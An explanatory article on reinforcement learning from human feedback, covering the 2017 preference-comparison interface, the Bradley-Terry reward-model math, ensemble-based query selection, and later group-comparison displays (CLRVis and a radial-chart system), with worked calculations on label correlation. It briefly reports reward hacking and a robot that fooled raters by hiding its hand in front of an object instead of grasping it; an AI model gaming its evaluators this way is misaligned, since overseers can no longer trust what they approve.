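# Interactive preference collection for reinforcement learning from human feedback: comparing agent behaviours in a visual interface

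## How human comparisons of behaviour become a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an artificial agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. In interactive preference collection, a program shows people (the raters) recordings of the agent, and they choose the behaviour they prefer. A learning algorithm turns their choices into a numerical score that the agent learns to maximise. Companies use the same method to tune language models, with raters comparing written answers. The behaviour of simulated robots and video game agents unfolds over time, so raters usually watch short videos of it.

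### Why a reward is hard to write

An agent is a program that acts in an environment. At each time step it receives a description of the current state (for a simulated robot, the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action, such as turning a joint, which leads to a new state. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that picks each action. One run of the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions, and a short stretch of a trajectory is called a segment, or clip. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment also returns a reward at every step, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

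Someone has to write the function that produces this number. For a video game, the score is often enough. A reward for a backflip is harder to write. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the lab's researchers spent two hours writing one for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Their function multiplied a term for backward roll by one plus 0.3 times the robot's height, then added two smaller terms for joint effort and backward sliding. The definition of a backflip does not determine the 0.3 weight on height. The robot did flip, but the researchers found the result "a lot less elegant" than a flip learned from human comparisons.

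When a reward formula is badly chosen, agents tend to find ways of collecting reward that the designer never intended. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives this failure, known as reward hacking, as one of the main reasons for learning from preferences instead.

People can often recognise a good backflip without being able to define one, but scoring everything an agent does would take them far too long, because agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead asked people to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions and fitted a second neural network, the reward model, to their answers. The reward model then scored the rest.

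### The training loop

The agent begins with a random policy, and the following steps repeat:

1. The agent acts in the environment under its current policy, and the program stores the trajectories.
2. The program cuts segments from those trajectories and selects a pair.
3. A rater watches the two clips and answers which is better.
4. The program records the pair and the answer as a preference label.
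5. A supervised learning algorithm fits the reward model to the labels collected so far.
6. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of the predicted reward, which changes the agent's behaviour and so the supply of clips.

In the 2017 system these steps ran in parallel, so the agent kept practising while the rater was still watching. As a result, the reward model changed while the agent was training on it, a difficulty that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes of the method in general.

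Christiano and colleagues spread the comparisons over the course of training because the simpler method, collecting them all at the start, had worked badly. A reward model fitted only to early behaviour has no labels for what a better agent does, and its predictions there can be wildly wrong. In Pong, some agents trained with such a model learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. On the robot tasks, the researchers took a quarter of the comparisons from the random policy at the beginning, then gradually asked for comparisons less often, reaching half the initial rate after two million time steps.

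Later algorithms kept the loop but changed parts of it. PEBBLE, the strongest method that Lee and colleagues tested in 2021, first lets the agent explore without feedback, so the first clips shown to raters contain a range of behaviours instead of the mostly incoherent movement a random policy would produce. PEBBLE also rescores the agent's stored experience whenever the reward model changes.

### From an answer to a number

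Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how a person's underlying reward produces a choice between two clips. This assumption is the preference model. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write $R_1$ for the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip 1, and $R_2$ for the same sum over clip 2. The predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 is

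$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

Training then looks for the reward model that makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels:

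$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right]$$

The pair $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ records the rater's answer as (1, 0) for clip 1, (0, 1) for clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the rater could not compare the clips, the program discards that pair of clips.

For example, the current reward model might assign rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the three steps of one clip of a walking robot, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three steps of another. The rewards sum to 1.5 and 0.5, a difference of 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that the rater will prefer the first clip. If the rater does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater prefers the second clip, the loss is about 1.31, and training raises the predicted rewards in the second clip and lowers those in the first. If the rater declares a tie, the loss is about 0.81, and training moves the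 two sums closer together.

A single label of this kind cannot show which of the three steps led the rater to prefer the clip, because the formula uses only the sums. The reward model has to learn this from many comparisons in which similar steps appear in different clips. Labels also cannot determine the zero point of the reward, because adding the same constant to every step leaves the probabilities unchanged when the clips are equally long. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the agent.

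The 2017 algorithm also allows for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. Without this assumption, the predicted probability of a "wrong" answer approaches zero as the gap between two clips' predicted rewards widens, so one careless keypress on an obvious pair can add a large loss, about 10 for a gap of 10. The assumption keeps every answer's predicted probability at 5% or higher, so the same mistake adds a loss of about 3.

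The summed reward of a segment, called its partial return, remains the basis of the most common preference model, according to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). This model makes the strong assumption that raters add up the good and bad moments of a clip, give no extra weight to the ending, and ignore whether the agent finishes in a promising position. Other preference models drop some of these assumptions, for instance by scoring a segment on how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. If raters judge differently from how the formula assumes, the reward model can fit their answers and still misrepresent what they want.

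### Choosing the next pair

Zhou and Biyik (2026) point out in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information. It therefore seems wasteful to ask a rater about a pair whose answer the system could have guessed. In active learning, the algorithm chooses the next comparison, usually where its predictions are least certain. According to Zhou and Biyik, the most common selection rule is still the one in the 2017 study, which uses disagreement within an ensemble.

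An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Christiano and colleagues used three, each fitted to its own random resample of the labels. They normalised each model's output, then averaged the results to get the agent's reward. To choose which pairs to show the rater, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed. Each model predicted the rater's answer for every candidate, and the program kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

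Suppose the three models estimate the probability that the rater prefers the first clip in a pair. Their estimates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for one pair, and 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 for another. Both sets average 0.5, but their variances are about 0.107 and 0.002. Any clear answer about the first pair will contradict at least one model. For the second pair, all three models predict that the clips are about equally good, so an answer would provide little information. The program sends the first pair to the rater because its variance is higher.

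Information gain is a more exact criterion, which measures how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about the reward model. If the three models are equally credible, the two pairs above score about 0.35 and 0.005 bits, so information gain ranks them in the same order as the simple rule. Estimating information gain well requires many plausible reward models, and training each one separately takes a lot of computation. Zhou and Biyik's own method draws them from a compressed description of a single network's parameters. In their tests, it ran much faster than an ensemble and needed the same number of labels or fewer. Another recent variant, *UBP2* (2026), ranks pairs by the average of the ensemble's predictions plus their spread.

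Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement probably helps, but the benefit is uneven and less clear than the method's popularity suggests. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), however, adopted disagreement sampling because it had reliably led to the best policies among the alternatives in *B-Pref*. *LEMUR* (2026) compared random choice with a related rule that picks the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed. The rule brought a modest gain, but random choice recovered most of the achievable performance, and the amount of behaviour each question covered mattered considerably more than which clips it contained. Ensemble disagreement also ignores whether a person can tell the two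 clips apart, so the rule can use up questions on pairs that raters find baffling.

### The 2017 interface

The OpenAI and DeepMind study by Christiano and colleagues was the first to make this loop work with large neural networks and complex tasks, and later rating screens followed its design. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, show that the rater saw two clips side by side, labelled "Left" and "Right", above four buttons for left is better, right is better, a tie, and can't tell. Raters could answer faster with the arrow keys. OpenAI later released an open-source version with a web page for raters. OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes this version as under 1,000 lines of code, excluding the agents.

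Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robot tasks and about 1.7 seconds for the Atari games, lengths the researchers chose by trial and error. Raters needed a while to understand what was happening in very short clips, and beyond a certain length, rating time grew in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. They also tried single frames on the robot tasks, but would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame.

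The raters were mostly contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. Their instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, were to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they saw. Each task came with a short guide. For Hopper, the main criterion was movement to the right, with height used to break ties. Raters had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

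An average answer took three to five seconds. The robot tasks used 700 human labels each and the Atari games 5,500, for a total of between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. For comparison, the researchers ran the same algorithm with a simulated rater, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward. (The true reward is the environment's own scoring function, which the learner never sees.)

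On the eight robot tasks, 700 labels brought the agent close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on a four-legged robot called Ant, where they did clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions told raters to favour a robot standing upright, which helped it learn to move. In Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones. The researchers suspected that this gap came from raters' mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the contractors' uneven working pace, which could concentrate the labels in a narrow range of situations. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, human labels worked better than simulated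 ones because raters gave credit for catching up with a car as well as for overtaking it.

These comparisons are limited. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated rater's results are averages of three or five runs, and one of the authors labelled two of the robot tasks because time was short. Still, the results suggest that a person's labels can be noisier than a perfect scorer's and yet teach the agent more, if the instructions direct the person's attention to the right thing.

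In the best-known result, Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons. These took less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The authors made the comparisons themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how a newcomer would fare.

What raters could see also affected what the agent learned. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Raters approved, and the reward model learned to assign this behaviour a high reward. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

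### What later designers objected to

The most common complaint is that the rater typically gives only one judgement at a time. Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) argue in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking* that this wastes human effort. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even a behaviour as simple as walking forward takes over 700 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues had been less worried. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, compared with about 25 dollars for computing, and saw diminishing returns in cutting the number of labels further. But that calculation depends on who is judging, and Kompatscher and colleagues have in mind doctors, whose time is expensive, and game designers pursuing their own ideas, whom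 a contractor cannot replace.

Raters also cannot choose what they compare, and Zhang and colleagues describe them as "forced to compare video snippets chosen by the algorithm". Kompatscher and colleagues explain why this could worsen the learned behaviour as well as frustrate the rater. If a robot is supposed to walk but every comparison shows only that standing is better than lying on the ground, it will learn to stand still. It also needs comparisons showing that crawling forward is better than lying still. In the 2017 interface, a rater who notices the first attempts at crawling can make that comparison only if the algorithm proposes it.

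Finally, raters see only one pair of behaviours at a time, with no view of the full range and no record of their earlier answers. Kompatscher and colleagues put the number of behaviours in a typical round of feedback at 100 to 200, which makes between 4,950 and 19,900 possible pairs. Raters may not know whether the better of two poor clips is the best the agent can currently do, or whether a clip from ten minutes ago was much closer to the goal. Both research groups responded with displays that show many behaviours at once and let raters compare whole groups of them.

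## Displays that let raters compare groups of behaviours

Zhang and colleagues presented CLRVis in 2022, a display in which the rater draws loops around groups of dots on a map and then ranks the groups. Each dot stands for a still image of the agent. Kompatscher and colleagues published a system in *Computer Graphics Forum* in November 2025 that has the rater pick groups of video clips from a circular chart and decide which of two groups is better.

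Both systems depend on placing similar behaviours close together so that a rater can judge a whole group at once. If a group of good clips includes a bad one, a single judgement of the group will be wrong about that clip. Much of the design work in both systems therefore goes into deciding which behaviours count as similar.

### CLRVis: a map of single states

A round of CLRVis (short for "CLusters Rankings with Visual assistance") begins with a scatterplot of 2,000 dots. Each dot represents the agent's state at one moment, and neighbouring dots should represent similar states. Hovering over a dot shows an image of that state beside the plot. After looking at dots in different places, the rater uses a lasso tool to draw around groups of states that seem about equally good, then types a ranking of the groups into a text box.

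The program turns this ranking into labels for pairs of states and refits the reward model. The agent then trains for another 100,000 or 250,000 time steps, depending on the task, before the rater gets a new plot.

Zhang and colleagues describe how such a map might work for a self-driving car. A rater might hover over the top right corner and find that all the states there show bendy roads. The rater might then zoom in and see one cluster where the car swerves into the other lane and another where it stays in its own, and could judge each cluster as a whole.

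The researchers also tried two other ways of judging the clusters. It was difficult for a person to give each cluster a numerical average reward, and comparing clusters two at a time worked less well than ranking several at once.

The program draws the map from a numerical description of each state, which it builds from two sources. The first is contrastive learning, a way of training a neural network to recognise visual similarity without human labels. The program renders each state as a 100 by 100 pixel image and takes random crops from it. The network learns to produce similar outputs for crops of the same image and different outputs for crops of different images. The output is an embedding, here a list of 512 numbers, and states that look alike tend to have similar embeddings.

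The second source is the reward model's own embedding, the intermediate values its network computes when predicting a reward. CLRVis adds this embedding to the visual one after the first round of feedback, so the first map depends only on appearance. On later maps, two postures that look alike can move apart if the reward model represents them differently.

Principal component analysis (PCA) shortens the combined list to 50 numbers by keeping only the directions along which the data vary most. Similarly, a photograph of a bicycle from the side keeps more of its shape than one from the front.

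A second method, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), reduces the 50 numbers for each state to a position on the screen. It converts the distances between each state and all the others into neighbour probabilities, which are high for close states and almost zero for distant ones. It then places a dot for each state on a plane and moves the dots in small steps until their neighbour probabilities match the original ones as closely as possible. A setting called perplexity controls roughly how many neighbours count. Zhang and colleagues set it to 30, so the position of each of the 2,000 dots depends mainly on a few dozen others.

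t-SNE is designed mainly to keep neighbours together, so it preserves long distances poorly. Two clusters far apart on the map are not necessarily more different than two that nearly touch, and a wide cluster does not necessarily contain more varied states than a compact one. A rater can use the map to find similar states but must look at the images to rank them by quality.

The map can only include states the agent has visited. In early versions of CLRVis, training sometimes got stuck with a poor policy, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that the maps contained too little variety. They began each practice run with the current policy and switched to random actions at a randomly chosen moment. This shows the rater some states the current policy would not reach by itself.

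Maps from later rounds appear easier to use. For Reacher, a simulated arm that must move to a fixed dot, Zhang and colleagues drew the maps from the start of training and after four and eight rounds of feedback. They coloured the maps by true reward, though a rater would not see these colours. States with similar rewards moved closer together over time, and on the later maps a small movement across the screen usually meant a small change in reward. The researchers concluded that clusters had become much easier to rank, but they based this on the pictures and did not time raters on early and late maps.

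Using the reward model to arrange the map also carries a risk. If the model wrongly treats a good posture and a bad one as equivalent, the map will tend to place them close together. A rater who lassoes the whole cluster will then give both the same rank, which leaves the model's error uncorrected. Hovering over the dots helps somewhat, but the rater sees only one image at a time and can lasso hundreds of dots after checking a few, so some labels will apply to states that nobody has looked at.

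CLRVis also cannot handle behaviour that takes time to recognise, such as a backflip. In a single image, a robot halfway through a flip may look the same as one that is falling over. One image is enough to recognise a headstand, which was one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues used for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They named video clips as the next step.

### Measuring the similarity of two clips

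Kompatscher and colleagues built their system for clips. The design goes back to Kompatscher's September 2024 master's thesis at Aalto University, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Faster Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which already included the circular chart and a linked view for watching groups. They have since released the code through a project page, *Interactive RLHF*.

A clip in this system lasts one second and has 30 frames. The program analyses the state behind each frame rather than the picture. A state is a list of joint angles and positions that can easily have 20 or more entries, which would make at least 600 numbers per clip.

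Comparing two clips frame by frame exaggerates small differences in timing. Suppose a robot's height over six frames is 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 in one clip and 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0 in another. Both show the same hop, but the second starts one frame earlier. The differences between matching frames are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to a distance of 4. A third clip in which the robot never leaves the ground is also at a distance of 4 from the first, so by this measure the same hop one frame earlier is as different from the first clip as no hop at all.

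Dynamic time warping solves this by letting one frame match several frames in the other clip, as long as the order stays the same. In the example, the first two zeros of the first clip both match the opening zero of the second. The 1, 2 and 1 line up exactly, and the last zero of the first clip matches the final two zeros of the second. The total distance falls to 0, while the distance to the clip without a hop is still 4.

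To find the best match, the program fills in a table. Let $d(i,j)$ be the difference between frame $i$ of one clip and frame $j$ of the other, and let $D(i,j)$ be the lowest total cost of matching the two clips up to those frames. Then

$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1),\; D(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The three options correspond to moving forward one frame in the first clip, the second, or both. The last entry in the table is the distance between the clips. The table does not have to be square, so the method also works for clips of different lengths. Kompatscher and colleagues needed this because an agent's behaviours often vary in length.

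Dynamic time warping can hide differences that matter to the rater. A quick kick and a slow one may appear nearly identical because the method stretches one to fit the other. This is harmless if the rater cares only about the form of the movement, but it could group good and bad clips together if speed is part of the goal.

### From distances to groups

Once the program has a distance for every pair of clips, it groups the clips by agglomerative hierarchical clustering. Each clip starts as its own group, and the program repeatedly merges the two closest groups until one group contains every clip. These merges form a tree, with single clips as its leaves and larger groups as its branches.

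For example, suppose clips A and B are at a distance of 1, clips C and D are at a distance of 2, and the four distances from A and B to C and D are 5, 6, 7 and 8. The program first joins A to B, then C to D. If it measures the distance between groups by averaging these four distances, a common method, it then joins the two groups at a distance of 6.5. A rater can then select A and B together, C and D together, or all four.

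A tree gives the rater ready-made groups of every size. On a scatterplot, the rater has to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins, which takes time and can introduce mistakes. Kompatscher and colleagues reasoned that a tree would be better even if its groups were only as good as those on a scatterplot, because the rater can skip this step.

They then tested whether the groups were in fact as good. In ten runs of one environment with a known true reward, they applied PCA, t-SNE and hierarchical clustering to the same time-warped distances. A clustering algorithm found the groups in the PCA and t-SNE scatterplots. For each run, they calculated the variance of the true reward within the groups, which is low when a group's members deserve similar scores.

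The tree had the lowest variance. Kompatscher and colleagues checked the difference with paired t-tests, which compare two methods run by run and divide the average difference by its standard error. They report t = 6.54 (p = 0.0001) against PCA and t = 4.47 (p = 0.0016) against t-SNE, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ten runs, these values mean that the tree's average advantage was about 2.1 times the standard deviation of the per-run differences for PCA and about 1.4 times for t-SNE.

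The test supports using a tree for this kind of data, but it is weaker evidence against CLRVis. All ten runs used one environment, and an algorithm drew the groups on the scatterplots. A person using a lasso might have drawn better or worse ones. More importantly, the t-SNE plots in this test used only movement data. CLRVis gives t-SNE visual features and features from the reward model, which are meant to bring states with similar rewards together. Kompatscher and colleagues write that t-SNE often fails to group similar behaviours, but they did not test it with those features.

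### The radial chart and the comparison view

The rater's screen has two linked parts. On the left, the exploration view shows all the clips from the current round as a tree bent into a circle. Each clip is a small segment on the innermost ring, and segments on the outer rings represent larger and larger groups. On the right, the comparison view plays the clips in the two groups the rater has selected.

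Kompatscher and colleagues chose the circular layout to fit a whole tree on the screen, make every group clickable, and leave room for lines between clips. An ordinary tree diagram wastes space because it grows mostly in one direction. A treemap, which draws groups as nested rectangles, uses space well, but its rectangles overlap and any lines would cross them. In the circular chart, the lines can run through the empty centre.

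People often read circular charts more slowly than charts with straight axes, but the exact layout may not matter much. Kompatscher and colleagues cite an earlier study of data labelling in which layout had little effect on how well people estimated a model's accuracy, and they focused on what the rater can do with the chart.

Clicking an outer segment selects every clip beneath it, and clicking an inner segment adds or removes one clip. Suppose a rater is teaching a robot to walk and selects a group of seven clips. In the comparison view, the robot shuffles forward in six clips and falls over in one. The rater can delete the clip of the fall or move it to the other group before choosing the better group. The program then converts that choice into several preference labels.

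This editing step is probably the most important difference from CLRVis for label quality. Both programs can put a behaviour in the wrong group, but here every behaviour in the group plays on screen before the rater decides. The rater still has to watch them all, and a misplaced clip is easier to miss in a larger group.

Coloured lines across the centre of the chart connect clips that the rater has already compared, with different colours at the preferred and rejected ends. These lines help raters avoid repeating a comparison and remember what they chose. The same clip can have both colours, since a rater may prefer a clumsy step to a fall but prefer a clean stride to the clumsy step. Grey lines mark comparisons that the program suggests.

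The program bundles the lines to keep the centre of the chart readable when there are many of them. It bends each line towards the route that connects its two clips through the tree, so lines between the same two branches run close together. The rater can then see which parts of the chart they have already compared, although a single line is harder to follow through a thick bundle.

Kompatscher and colleagues left the model's predicted reward for each clip out of the chart so that raters would judge by their own preferences. If raters deferred to the predictions, their labels would tend to confirm the model's mistakes. But hiding the predictions also keeps raters from seeing, for example, that the model gave a fall a high score, which would tell them exactly what to correct.

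CLRVis does not display predicted rewards either, but they influence its map through the reward model's features. In the radial chart, the reward model affects only the grey lines, which show where the models disagree but not which clip they score higher. The position of a clip comes from the tree, which depends only on movement.

### How the program suggests two groups

Raters can choose every comparison themselves, but they cannot explore all the possibilities and may keep returning to the most obvious ones. The grey lines point them to comparisons for which the reward models' predictions are uncertain. As in the 2017 system, Kompatscher and colleagues measure this uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of three models.

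The program gives each possible pair of groups, $g_1$ and $g_2$, a score:

$$s(g_1,g_2) = \frac{v_{\text{inter}}}{r\,v_{\text{intra}}+\epsilon}, \qquad r = \frac{\max(|g_1|,|g_2|)}{\min(|g_1|,|g_2|)}$$

The between-group variance, $v_{\text{inter}}$, measures how much the models' predictions differ, averaged over all pairs with one clip from each group. The within-group variance, $v_{\text{intra}}$, is the same average for pairs from the same group. For groups of six and four clips, the first average covers 24 pairs, and the second covers 15 pairs from the larger group and 6 from the smaller. The size ratio $r$ is the larger group's size divided by the smaller's, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number, such as 0.00000001, that prevents division by zero. The program suggests the pair of groups with the highest score.

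The following example uses a between-group variance of 0.30 and a within-group variance of 0.10 throughout, so only the group sizes change:

| Group sizes | Size ratio | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 1 | 0.30 / (1 × 0.10) | 3.0 |
| 6 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.30 / (1.5 × 0.10) | 2.0 |
| 8 and 2 | 4 | 0.30 / (4 × 0.10) | 0.75 |

The formula penalises unequal group sizes strongly, although Kompatscher and colleagues describe the penalty as slight. Groups of eight and two need four times as much between-group variance as two equal groups to reach the same score. This could hinder useful comparisons early in training, when the agent may have produced many failures and only one or two promising attempts. The rater can still select those clips by hand.

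Because the formula divides between-group variance by within-group variance, it can also give a higher score to a comparison on which the models disagree less. Two equal groups with a between-group variance of 0.03 and a within-group variance of 0.005 score 6.0, twice the score of the equal groups in the table. Yet the models disagree only a tenth as much about which group is better, so they would probably learn less from the rater's answer. The 2017 rule for single pairs avoids this problem because it ranks pairs by the amount of disagreement alone.

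A group with low within-group variance can also contain clips of unequal quality. Low variance shows only that the models' predictions agree, and all the models may predict that one clip is far better than the rest. The program relies on the clustering to separate such clips and on the rater to remove any that it misses.

At the start of training, the models have seen few labels or none, so their disagreement is a poor guide to what the rater should compare. Both research groups cite earlier experiments by Bernard and colleagues on labelling data for classification, which suggest that letting people choose examples from a visual display can help with this "cold start". According to Kompatscher and colleagues, such a display could outperform active learning in those experiments if it separated the data well. The benefit of letting raters choose therefore depends on how well the display groups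 the behaviours.

### Limits of the design

Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours per round and using attentive, well-trained raters. The limit of 200 makes sense because single clips occupy the chart's innermost and shortest ring. If that ring had a radius of 200 pixels, each of 200 clips would get a segment about six pixels wide. CLRVis can show ten times as many behaviours because it draws only a dot for each and no lines.

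The authors also doubt that the design would work for behaviours that can differ in thousands of ways. Their example is the language model Llama 3, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 4,096 numbers. The chart needs only a distance between each pair of behaviours, however many numbers describe them. Finding a distance that reflects what raters care about would be harder, because two answers can share most of their words even when only one is true.

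Another limit is that the chart's segments do not show what the clips contain, so a rater has to select a group to find out what kind of behaviour it holds. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest marking a few representative clips in each group. One of the experts who tried the system asked for a preview when the mouse hovers over a segment, which the researchers think could be added. CLRVis already offers this kind of preview for its still images.

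## What one verdict on two groups is worth as training data

A rater who compares two groups of behaviours gives one verdict, but the reward models in both systems use the Bradley-Terry formula to learn from pairs of single behaviours. Each system therefore has to convert the verdict into preference labels for such pairs. The two systems do this differently, which affects how much weight a verdict gets and how far its mistakes spread.

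### Two conversion rules

CLRVis pairs every member of the better group with every member of the worse one, so groups of sizes $m$ and $n$ produce $m \times n$ labels. Kompatscher and colleagues draw only $\max(m,n)$ pairs, chosen so that every member appears at least once.

Suppose a rater prefers a group of six clips to a group of four. The all-pairs rule produces 6 × 4 = 24 labels, with each clip in the larger group appearing in four and each clip in the smaller group appearing in six. The sampling rule produces six labels, one for each clip in the larger group. The four clips in the smaller group are shared among those six labels, so at least one of them appears more than once.

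The difference grows with group size. Two groups of eight produce 64 labels under the first rule and eight under the second. In CLRVis, ranking five clusters of 20 states each produces 4,000 labels, because the clusters form ten pairs and each pair produces 400 labels. Zhang and colleagues write that such a ranking could contain 4,000 times more information than a single comparison. They do not expect it to save human time by the same factor, because many labels might be similar and not very informative.

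Kompatscher and colleagues found that policies trained with the all-pairs rule were "often stuck in local optima", meaning mediocre behaviour that small changes do not improve. They say that sampling fewer pairs avoids overfitting to a poor reward. They give no figures for this in the main text, so it is unclear how often policies got stuck or how much worse they performed. The all-pairs rule may also have contributed to the stuck policies that Zhang and colleagues blamed on too little variety in their maps. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes only the conversion rule.

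### One judgement counted many times

The all-pairs rule may cause statistical problems. The cross-entropy loss adds up the losses of all the labels, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, and this is correct only if the labels are independent given the reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) state this condition in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* for their formula for combining several pieces of human feedback.

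Labels derived from one verdict are not independent. If a verdict produces 24 labels and the rater misjudges which group is better, all 24 are wrong, whereas 24 separate judgements would rarely all be wrong.

Suppose two reward models seem equally plausible. The first predicts that every clip in group A scores 1 higher than every clip in group B, and the second predicts the reverse. A rater then makes a single judgement in favour of A. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, recording that judgement as one label makes the first model about 2.7 times as likely as the second. Recording it as six labels makes the first model about 400 times as likely, and recording it as 24 labels makes it about 26 billion times as likely.

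The more labels a verdict produces, the more strongly a mistaken verdict pushes the reward model towards the wrong preference. If the model correctly predicts a gap of 1 and the rater chooses the wrong group, the total loss is 1.3 for one label, 7.9 for six and 31.5 for 24.

A choice between two groups, like one between two clips, carries at most one bit of information. Five clusters can be ranked in 120 ways, so a full ranking carries at most 6.9 bits, even if the program turns it into 4,000 labels. A CLRVis rater also indicates that the states within each cluster seem about equally good, but the program doesn't use this information because it makes labels only from states in different clusters. It could keep the information by recording some pairs from the same cluster as ties.

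*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the same problem at OpenAI. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass over it. They then kept each ranking's pairs together in training and averaged their loss. This stopped the overfitting and made the model much better at predicting preferences it had not seen. The experiment used written answers and full rankings, but it shows that correlated labels can damage a reward model.

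The same division would work for groups. If each of the 24 labels had a weight of 1/24, the verdict would count as one comparison, but CLRVis gives every label full weight. Kompatscher and colleagues reduce the number of labels, which helps, but a verdict on two groups of eight still produces eight times as many labels as a verdict on two clips.

*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reduces dependence in another way, by splitting each ranking into pairs that have no items in common. The pairs are then independent under the paper's ranking model. Groups of six and four would give four such pairs, with two clips left over. Neither this method nor the sampling rule would make the labels from a group verdict independent, because they would all still favour the same group.

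### How grouping changes the number of wrong labels

Kompatscher and colleagues argue that raters make fewer mistakes when they compare two uniform groups, because random errors in perception are less likely to reverse the order of two groups than of two single clips. But a correct verdict can produce wrong labels if the groups overlap in quality. Neither paper calculates the size of these two effects, so the following calculation does so under simple assumptions.

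Suppose every clip has a true quality, and the rater perceives it with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent, and the average quality of the two groups differs by 1. If the rater compares two single clips with this gap, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. If the rater compares the average of eight clips with the average of eight others, the errors mostly cancel, and the standard deviation falls to $\sqrt{1/8 + 1/8} = 0.5$. The chances of choosing the wrong side are

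$$\Phi\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.24 \quad \text{for single clips}, \qquad \Phi\left(-\frac{1}{0.5}\right) \approx 0.02 \quad \text{for groups of eight},$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For groups of six and four, the chance is about 6%.

Suppose that true quality also varies within each group, again with a standard deviation of 1. If the program picks one clip from each group, the clip from the worse group is better about 24% of the time, so about 24% of the derived labels are wrong even when the verdict is right. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.5, about 8% of the labels are wrong.

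The table combines both kinds of error for groups of eight. The last column shows how often a rater would be wrong when judging pairs from the same groups one at a time.

| Spread of quality within each group | Wrong labels if the verdict is right | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels if the rater judges each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| 1 | 24% | 25% | 21% |

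Grouping greatly improves the labels when quality is uniform within each group, but when quality varies there as much as the rater's perception does, the derived labels are slightly worse than individual judgements.

The conversion rule affects how often the program repeats an error, but not the expected share of wrong labels. Suppose one of the six clips in the better group is worse than all four clips in the other group. The all-pairs rule produces four wrong labels out of 24, and the sampling rule produces one out of six. The share is the same, but the all-pairs rule gives the reward model the same wrong information about that clip four times. Mistakes in separate judgements are more scattered and can partly cancel out.

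By the same rough calculation, a verdict on two uniform groups of eight is worth about three ordinary comparisons as evidence about which group is better. The odds that the rater is right are about 43 to 1, compared with about 3.2 to 1 for a single pair, and it would take a little over three independent answers in agreement to reach 43 to 1. The verdict counts as eight comparisons under the sampling rule and 64 under the all-pairs rule. Dividing the loss by the number of labels would count it as one, which is too few but closer than either.

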